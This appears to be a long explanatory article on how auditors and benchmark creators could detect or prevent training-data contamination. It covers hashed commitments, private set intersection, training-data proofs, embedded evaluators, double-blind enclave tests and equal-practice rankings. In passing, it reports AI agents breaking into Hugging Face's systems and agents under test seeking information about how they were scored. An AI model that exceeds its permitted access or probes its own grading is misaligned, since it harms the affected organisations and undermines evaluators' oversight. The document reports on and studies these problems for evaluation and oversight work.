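Before each stage of training, the developer hashes every record. For RL, a record would include the prompt, the reference answer and the grader. The developer then hashes the resulting strings in pairs, repeats this with the results until one string remains, and publishes that string with the date. Later, the auditor recomputes the string from the records and checks that it matches the published one.

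This structure, called a Merkle tree, also allows spot checks. The developer can prove that one prompt belongs to a set of 105,000, about the size of Olmo 3's RL data, by supplying the prompt and the 17 strings needed to recompute the top string. An auditor could verify a sample of 1,000 prompts without receiving the other 104,000.

Hashing takes very little computing power, and the final string reveals nothing about the data. Developers could start now, even if no audit is planned, because they cannot backdate a commitment later. But an auditor can use the published string to confirm only that the records have not changed since that date. If the developer left the test items out of the records before hashing them, the strings would still match.

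### Matching encrypted fingerprints

If the test items are also secret, the two sides can compare encrypted fingerprints, a technique called private set intersection. One version relies on the fact that when two parties each raise a number to a secret power, the order doesn't affect the result, since (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ equals (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ.

The example below uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. A hash function has turned the auditor's three test items into the fingerprints 2, 3 and 13, and the developer's three training prompts into 3, 6 and 8. The auditor's secret power is 3 and the developer's is 5.

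| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The auditor raises 2, 3 and 13 to the power 3 and sends the results | 8, 4, 12 |
| The developer raises these to the power 5 and returns them in the same order | 16, **12**, 18 |
| The developer raises its own 3, 6 and 8 to the power 5, shuffles the results and sends them | 16, 13, 2 |
| The auditor raises these to the power 3 | 2, **12**, 8 |

The number 12 appears in both of the auditor's final lists. It is second in the list that kept its order, so the auditor learns that the second test item was among the training prompts. The auditor does not learn what the other prompts were, and the developer learns only how many test items there are. With numbers this small, either side could find the other's secret power by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

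This method finds only identical text. Comparing fingerprints of every eight-word sequence would also catch near-copies, but not reworded items. Matching by meaning would require cryptography that takes much more computation, or a secure enclave, a processor that keeps data encrypted while working on it. Nobody can read the matched pairs, so nobody could tell a stock phrase from a leaked test item.

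An auditor could also abuse the method by submitting pages of a novel instead of test items, to find out whether the developer had trained on the book. To prevent this, the benchmark's creator could publish a hash of the test file beforehand, and a third party could check that the auditor used that file. A developer could cheat more easily, by leaving a prompt out of the data being checked.

### How the auditor knows that nothing is missing

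All these designs compare the test with whatever records the developer supplies. A developer can therefore hide a leak by withholding a file, without breaking any encryption, and an honest developer with poor records could leave out the same file by accident. The auditor has to verify that the records match the training run and that the run produced the model customers use.

Training software can log each prompt as the model receives it. An auditor could draw 1,000 random entries from the log and look for each one in the declared records. If a run of 105,000 prompts included 500 undeclared test items, the sample would contain at least one of them about 99% of the time. With 50 undeclared items, the chance falls to 38%. Checking the whole log would remove this sampling error, but the developer writes the log and could delete entries.

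An auditor can partly check the log against records of computing use. If the processors ran for many more hours than the logged training required, the log is missing something. But 50 extra prompts would add only about 0.05% to the run, a difference that restarts and failed jobs could easily hide.

Records of the audited training run may also miss contamination that happened outside it. A developer could train an early version on the test items and start the audited run from that version, or use a contaminated model to write synthetic training data. The records therefore have to go back to the first stage of training, and ideally cover the models that wrote the data. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", where a company keeps many versions of a model and an auditor may examine the cleanest one. They suggest using statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm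 that the audited version is the one in use.

Some of the best evidence would come from people. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, and want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Auditors could also ask data vendors what they delivered, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a client's balance. That would expose a purchase the company left out of its records, but not a benchmark that an employee downloaded from GitHub.

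### Proofs of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced a certain set of weights. Checking this by repeating the training would take as much computation as the original run, and small hardware differences would still prevent an exact match.

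In their procedure, the developer instead hands over a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The developer must also derive the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training data.

Suppose there are four documents, and the seed puts them in the order C, A, D, B. If the developer later replaces document B in the transcript with a harmless one, the hash changes and the new seed gives an unrelated order. The chance that this order matches the order used in training is 1 in 24, and it is negligible for a real dataset.

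To test the claimed order, the verifier checks whether the model fits the claimed text unusually well right after training on it, since this effect is brief. The verifier subtracts the model's loss, or prediction error, on the claimed text from its average loss on held-out text. If the loss is 3.2 on held-out text and 3.0 on the claimed text, the difference is 0.2. This difference should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the text. The verifier can also retrain a suspicious segment from one checkpoint and measure how much the result differs from the next checkpoint.

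Choi and colleagues tested these checks on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to a billion. The checks detected transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints. The new tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the original training when run on a 1% sample of the data. Retraining segments takes additional computation and requires hardware that can reproduce them.

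For benchmark overlap, the important case is a developer that trains on everything it declares and also on some test items. The loss test generally cannot find undeclared text because the verifier does not know which text to try, but an auditor looking for overlap can try the benchmark itself. The auditor could check whether the model's fit to the test items jumps between two checkpoints, using unpublished items of the same kind as a control. That should work better than testing only the finished model, but rewording and RL would probably weaken this signal too.

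An auditor can use retraining to detect undeclared data without knowing what it is, but only in large amounts. The smallest addition in the main experiments was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. A benchmark of 500 items with 1,000 tokens each would be 500,000 tokens, one-fiftieth of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions. The method can therefore support a claim about the general make-up of a training set, but not a claim that the set contained no test items.

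The procedure does not cover reinforcement learning (RL). The seed has to come from the complete dataset, but in RL the model generates much of the data during training. Even the choice of prompts can depend on the model, as it does in the DAPO system.

Part of this approach could still work for RL. The prompts, reference answers and graders usually exist before the run, and they matter more than the model's attempts in a search for overlap. A developer could hash them in advance and log the attempts as the model writes them. An auditor could then take a sample of training steps, recompute the weight changes from the logged attempts, and compare them with the saved checkpoints. A match would show that the declared prompts were used in those steps, but the auditor could miss a short burst of undeclared training between them.

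### How much access an audit would need

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with dozens of outside co-authors. The paper proposes audits of companies' safety and security, not of their benchmark scores, but its four "AI Assurance Levels" give an idea of how much access an auditor would need to check training data. The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026.

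| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees of the training data | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Parts of the data and samples of the logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The training data, with cryptographic records of its use | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
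| 4, very high | Continuous | The training data, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 audit would add little to an overlap statement, because the auditor would still be relying on the developer's word. At level 2, the result would depend on the sample. An auditor who saw a random tenth of the prompts would expect to see 5 of 50 leaked items, but if all 50 were in one file outside the sample, the auditor would see none. A full search needs level 3 data access. Only level 4 is designed to catch a company determined to deceive its auditors.

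That standard is probably higher than most benchmark scores require. The confirmed leaks in Soofi S and Olmo 3 were accidents, and an auditor with complete records and a good search method could have found them without safeguards against fraud. An overlap audit could also cost much less than these estimates, which are for broader audits of a company's safety practices.

### Evaluators inside the companies

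Auditors may soon have the necessary access for other reasons. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often saw only a model's final version, shortly before its release.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic gave training information as an example of what it could not share publicly, so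 someone with inside access would have to check whether the training data overlaps with benchmarks.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise, and the company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they gave assessors less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

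These arrangements are about safety. Even evaluators with access to a company may not see its training data. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, by agreement, their review did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants outsiders to assess training runs too. Its proposal would give them access to fine-tuning datasets, RL environments and the model's attempts at training tasks, so they could look for signs that the model is hiding its aims. An evaluator with that access could also search for benchmark items with little extra work.

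Access alone does not produce a finding, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. A statement that METR has access to Anthropic, for example, does not help a reader judge a mathematics score. A useful finding would be as specific as a good overlap statement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

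### Independence and payment

An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies provide it with access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company that dislikes a report can refuse access for the next one.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, cannot address this pressure. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs at the company and pending job offers. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 with approval but share the concern about future access. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

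Financial auditing is a model for AI, but it also shows the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that competition for audit contracts led to rubber-stamping before the 2008 financial crisis. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also list other ways to fund audits, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. A benchmark leaderboard could apply that rule by charging every developer the same fee and assigning the auditor itself.

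Auditors checking for benchmark overlap could not follow financial audit methods too closely, however. A financial auditor tests samples and looks for errors large enough to matter to investors, so a mistake affecting 0.05% of transactions would often be too small to count. Fifty prompts out of 105,000 are also about 0.05%, but they could include a tenth of the items in a 500-item benchmark.

The other large difference is that listed companies must undergo audits. From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law called SB 315 will require independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to MINT Research, these audits will check compliance with the law, and summaries will be published. They would give auditors experience of handling AI companies' secrets, but would not require a developer to let anyone compare its RL prompts with a benchmark.

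## Could tests the developer never sees take the place of disclosure?

An auditor needs access to the training data, which developers are reluctant to give. A benchmark's creator can make that access unnecessary by never giving the developer the test. The training data should then not contain the test items, and readers of the score do not need to know what else is in it. The main exception is an item borrowed from a public source, which the developer may also have collected.

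This can only help with future tests. It cannot repair scores on SWE-bench Verified or MATH-500, whose items have been public for years.

### Ways to hold a test back

With a private split, the creator publishes some items to show what the test is like and keeps the others for scoring. Epoch AI did something similar when it withheld a set of FrontierMath problems from OpenAI. With an escrowed test set, a third party holds all the items and runs the tests. A creator can also use each item only once, as an examination board does, but at the $300 to $1,000 per problem that Epoch AI paid, a new set of 500 items would cost $150,000 to $500,000 for every round of testing.

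A model has to receive even a private test's questions to answer them. An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run the test on its own computers. To test a closed model, the evaluator normally sends the questions to the developer through the developer's interface, so a private test is unseen only the first time that developer's models take it.

Developers have long promised evaluators not to log private test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that these promises depend on trust and cannot rule out an accidental leak into later training. A developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model's weights, but the weights are among its most valuable assets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

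A developer that gets a score for every version it submits can tune toward a secret test without seeing a question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated testing on the same held-back items as a form of contamination, even though no test item enters the training data. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a company whose models were weaker on average outranked a stronger competitor by testing several models in private and publishing the best. The holder of a secret test therefore has to limit how many versions a company may submit, or publish all the results.

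| Form of test | What the developer can see beforehand | What the developer learns from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Private split, through the developer's interface | Public items of the same kind | The private questions |
| Escrowed test set, through the developer's interface | A description and perhaps some samples | All the questions |
| Items used once, through the developer's interface | Items from earlier rounds | All the questions, but too late to help |
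| Hashed answers | All the questions | Which answers are right |
| Double-blind test | A description and perhaps some samples | At most the score, if the protection works |

### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a benchmark with public questions and hidden answers. An expert writes a question, runs the question and its answer together through a hash function, and publishes the question and the resulting string. Anyone can hash a model's answer in the same way and see whether the strings match. Before publication, other experts answer the same questions, and the organiser drops any question on which their hashed answers differ.

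Each answer, such as the name of a chemical, has to be short and have one standard form, because a difference of one character changes the whole hash. It also has to be hard to guess. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function, which could take about a minute per guess on one processor core. That would still not protect an AIME answer, because there are only 1,000 possible answers and a single core could try them all in about 17 hours.

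Bricman designed the method for tests of dangerous knowledge, where publishing the answers could do harm. The method protects much less well against contamination. A developer could hire experts to answer the public questions, or train on the model's own majority answers, as Zuo and colleagues did. It could also use the hash as a grader for reinforcement learning (RL), since a match or mismatch is the same kind of signal as the DAPO grader's.

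### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which the evaluator would not see the model's weights and the developer would not see the questions. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI ran one evaluation using prompts that MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, supplied from its safety benchmark AILuminate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) ran another with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined provided PySyft, the open-source software that coordinated the work.

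The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The people who wrote them had signed strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its working groups.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI security institute had tested the method earlier, in 2024, with public materials instead of real secrets. The model was GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, and Trask and colleagues report that the test was five rows from a biology dataset.

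The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them rents a secure enclave from a cloud company. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed record of the software it is running.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each party gives the other a mock version of its model or test to develop against.
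5. Both parties upload their real code and confidential material.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may be hidden, and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed should get them.

In the AILuminate evaluation, AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand, then decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. Google was not supposed to see the prompts or the responses.

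### How an enclave proves what it is running

The evaluator has to know what software is in the enclave before sending it prompts. An enclave chip can provide this information because its manufacturer has burned secret numbers into it. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature.

When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the lowest-level software up to the application. The chip signs a report containing all these hashes, a new encryption key, and a random number sent by the evaluator. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new, and the key ties the evaluator's connection to this enclave.

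The evaluator also needs to know which software the expected hashes correspond to. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning it always gives the same result, the evaluator can build the software and calculate the hashes itself, or ask someone it trusts to do so. Otherwise, the evaluator knows only that the enclave is running some fixed program.

While the test runs, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. An employee of the cloud company who removed a memory module would find only encrypted data.

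Encryption would be useless if the approved software copied the prompts to the developer. The operating system therefore has no screen, keyboard or remote login. The developer's own code is a harder problem, because the developer may want to hide parts of it. Hidden code can therefore call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. For example, it could multiply two tables of numbers but not open a network connection.

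### How much the pilot leaves to trust

Trask and colleagues describe three gaps between this design and the pilot. Google ran the model with its own server software, and replacing all the proprietary parts with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list, which it knew and accepted.

Outsiders also cannot reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

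The third gap is that Google's own services sign and verify the report on what the enclave is running. Normally, an enclave's user has to trust only that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not collude to break the protection. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but the technical paper supports a weaker claim, that Google could not see them if its own software and verification service worked as described.

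Even so, the pilot's protection is much better than a promise not to log questions. The confirmed leaks in Soofi S and Olmo 3 were accidents, and prompts are unlikely to get from an encrypted machine into a training set by accident. The remaining gaps matter mainly if the developer is trying to cheat. An evaluator worried about that could rent the enclave from a different cloud company and check the chip manufacturer's signature directly.

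Trask and colleagues report no scores from either evaluation, so the pilot shows that the method can run but not how well Gemini performed. All the authors work for the five participating organisations, so the evidence that the method ran as described comes from the participants themselves. A published result with the number of prompts and a margin of error would be more useful to a reader comparing models.

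### From the tested weights to the product

A score from an enclave applies to the weights the developer uploaded. Customers use a model on the developer's ordinary servers, which the enclave's signed report does not cover. A developer could upload a more cautious version for a safety test and sell another, or test the version it sells and replace it a month later.

The enclave could release a hash of the weights along with the score, and the developer could promise to sell a model with the same hash. To check that promise, customers would need a signed report from the servers that answer their questions. Until developers offer one, an evaluator can send some non-secret prompts to both the copy in the enclave and the public product. If the two versions gave clearly different answers to 2% of prompts, comparing the answers to 200 prompts would reveal at least one difference about 98% of the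 time. The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator would have to send each prompt several times.

Products with identical weights can still differ, because a company may add hidden instructions or filters that block some questions and answers. These additions can greatly change safety test results, though they probably matter less for a mathematics score.

The method also has to work for larger models. Memory encryption should slow the test by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle. But the pilot used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of enclaves. Tests of agents would also need tools and graders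 inside the protected environment, and METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test had themselves sought information about how they were scored.

In March, five months before Google announced the pilot, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The two will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and the results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not require any developer to submit a model.

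### Mistakes nobody outside can find

Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find. Because OpenAI and others could read the tasks and tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, they could show that many of the tasks were faulty. If those benchmarks had been secret, outsiders would have seen only that scores had stopped rising, and might have concluded that the models had stopped improving.

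Mistakes are especially likely to go unnoticed in test items that no model has ever processed. OpenAI knew which SWE-bench problems to examine because its model o3 kept failing them. The holder of an unused reserve set has no record of failures and must find the mistakes by reading the items.

As a partial solution, the holder of a secret test could publish a random sample of its items after each round. Suppose the test has 500 items and the holder publishes 50. If 30% of the items are faulty, about 15 of the published ones will be, and outsiders will soon notice. If only ten items in the whole test are faulty, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one. The holder would have to replace the 50 items after publishing them. Independent reviewers could also read the whole test under a confidentiality agreement, which would avoid publishing any items but require readers to trust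 the reviewers.

### Practice on similar tasks

A developer that never sees a test can still buy training tasks like those in it. In *how bad data teaches models to write*, a discussion published by Mechanize, which builds such tasks, the engineer Stephen Yang describes evals, RL environments and benchmarks as different ways to measure how well a model performs a task. A vendor that can write one of these can usually write the others.

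A developer can work out what training data to buy without seeing the secret items. A private split comes with public examples, and even an escrowed test needs a description of what it measures. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automatic method for choosing pretraining text that resembles benchmark examples. The researchers trained a simple program to score documents by their similarity to those examples, then kept the highest-scoring 10% of the text. A developer could use a benchmark's public examples in the same way to raise its score on the private split.

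In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, Olmo 3 improved about as much on the mysteries it had not seen as on those it had, so keeping the unseen half in an enclave would not have prevented the gain on that half.

Secrecy also prevents an honest developer from checking its training data against the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of public benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The researchers could not have done this with an escrowed test. If a vendor's writer had used the same idea in a training task and a secret test item, neither the developer nor the holder of the test would know unless they arranged a confidential comparison, which an auditor might run.

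### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

A large comparison of benchmarks seems to show that secrecy achieves little. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

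They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and scores are close to the highest observed. To measure this, they divide the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which gives *R*. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), so it is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with its standard error.

On MATH-500, for example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The study puts the standard error of the difference at 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.30 and the index about 0.92. That standard error is larger than usual because the formula replaces the number of items with its square root, about 22 for MATH-500, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 500 items, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index only about 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number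 of items for every benchmark, the ranking stayed similar, but more than 80% of the benchmarks moved to a different saturation class.

The finding on secrecy is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose 50% of public benchmarks are saturated and secrecy cuts that rate to 25%. Two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time, so the study could easily miss a large benefit. The study also compares benchmarks at one point in time and does not track how quickly each became saturated.

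More importantly, a test can be saturated without being contaminated. Five models with clean training data can all score 99% on a private test because they have mastered it. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If five models would all score 80% and a leak raises one to 90%, the gap at the top grows and the index falls. The study therefore cannot show whether hidden items give more reliable scores.

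It does support the narrower claim that hiding the items will not by itself keep a test useful for comparing the best models. In a joint analysis, saturation was most consistently linked to a benchmark's age and number of items, and older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimisation against a fixed target is a likely reason, though their data cannot establish the cause. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions, had a saturation index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and hidden subsets that change over time, among other measures, so they do see some use for secrecy.

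### Giving every model the same practice

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has developed a different remedy with several colleagues. The tester gives every model the same practice just before the test, rather than trying to prevent practice. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

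The idea began with a distinction between training on test data and training on the test task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider the second legitimate but argue that it distorts comparisons, since a model may beat another only because its developer trained it on more material like the test's. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, newer models seemed to outperform older ones of similar scale, but this advantage disappeared after adjustment for such training.

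Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the remedy on 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on the training portion of each of 24 benchmarks, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models. In each case, they trained the model on the examples five times at each of three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and then ran the ordinary test.

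If benchmarks measure something general, they should rank the models in similar orders. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

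These results are strong, but higher agreement between benchmarks does not prove that the new rankings are right. Fine-tuning could make all the benchmarks reflect the same thing, such as the amount of computation used in pretraining, and hide real differences between models. The researchers did find that a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before, and that this factor rose with pretraining computation. They interpret it as the model's potential, or how well it can do after adaptation, and accept that ordinary tests remain useful for judging a model as it is.

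Equal practice should remove much of the advantage a model gains from learning a type of problem, as Olmo 3 did with MuSR. It should help less when a model has memorized answers, as Olmo 3 did from exact copies of MBPP items, because practising other Python exercises would not teach those answers to a model that had not seen the items. Equal practice therefore works best on items the developer has never seen, which makes it more a complement to a secret test than a substitute for one.

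The remedy might also reduce the reward for tuning a model to a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a leaderboard as a game in which developers can spend resources to raise their scores. Suppose two companies have equally good models, first place is worth 10 units of money, and the company that spends more on preparation wins it. If one spends 3, the other should spend slightly more, and the first should then raise its own spending. Once the spending approaches 10, the losing company does better to spend nothing, but then the winner can cut its spending and the contest starts again, so the companies never reach a point where neither wants to change what it spends.

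This example is simplified, but *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create games with no stable outcome (Nash equilibrium). When models get equal practice, and under conditions the researchers call mild, exactly one stable outcome exists, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. The result depends on practice removing most of the benefit of extra preparation, and a developer with a copy of the test could still gain an advantage.

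### Practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no official training set, so the tester has to choose the training data, and the choice can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

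Wang and Heckel propose using reinforcement learning instead. They first train the model on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, using the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues. The choice of the first question changed the MATH-500 result by less than a point. To check that the model was not just learning the particular questions, they trained models on half of the benchmark and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

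Wang and Heckel collected published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by 27 points on average. After every model was trained on the task, the gap almost vanished, though one model that had been trained on responses from DeepSeek's much stronger R1 kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may come from familiarity with the task.

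Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an awkward choice for this experiment because it could complete about half of the MATH-500 problems word for word. Practice may have closed the gap by helping the base model recall solutions it had already seen. But the researchers found a similar pattern in Llama models, which showed little sign of such exposure, so recall probably does not explain the whole result.

Both forms of practice require the tester to change the model's weights. Anyone can do this with an open model, but Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt acknowledge that some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning. They blame the providers for this and hope that demand for such tests will encourage more openness. A provider that offers fine-tuning through its own interface would receive the practice material and then the test questions.

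An enclave could in principle solve this too. The developer would upload the weights, the evaluator would upload practice tasks and secret test items, and both the fine-tuning and the test would run inside the enclave. But fine-tuning needs more memory than running a model, and the developer would have to let someone else's code change a copy of its weights. The 2026 pilot did not attempt this.
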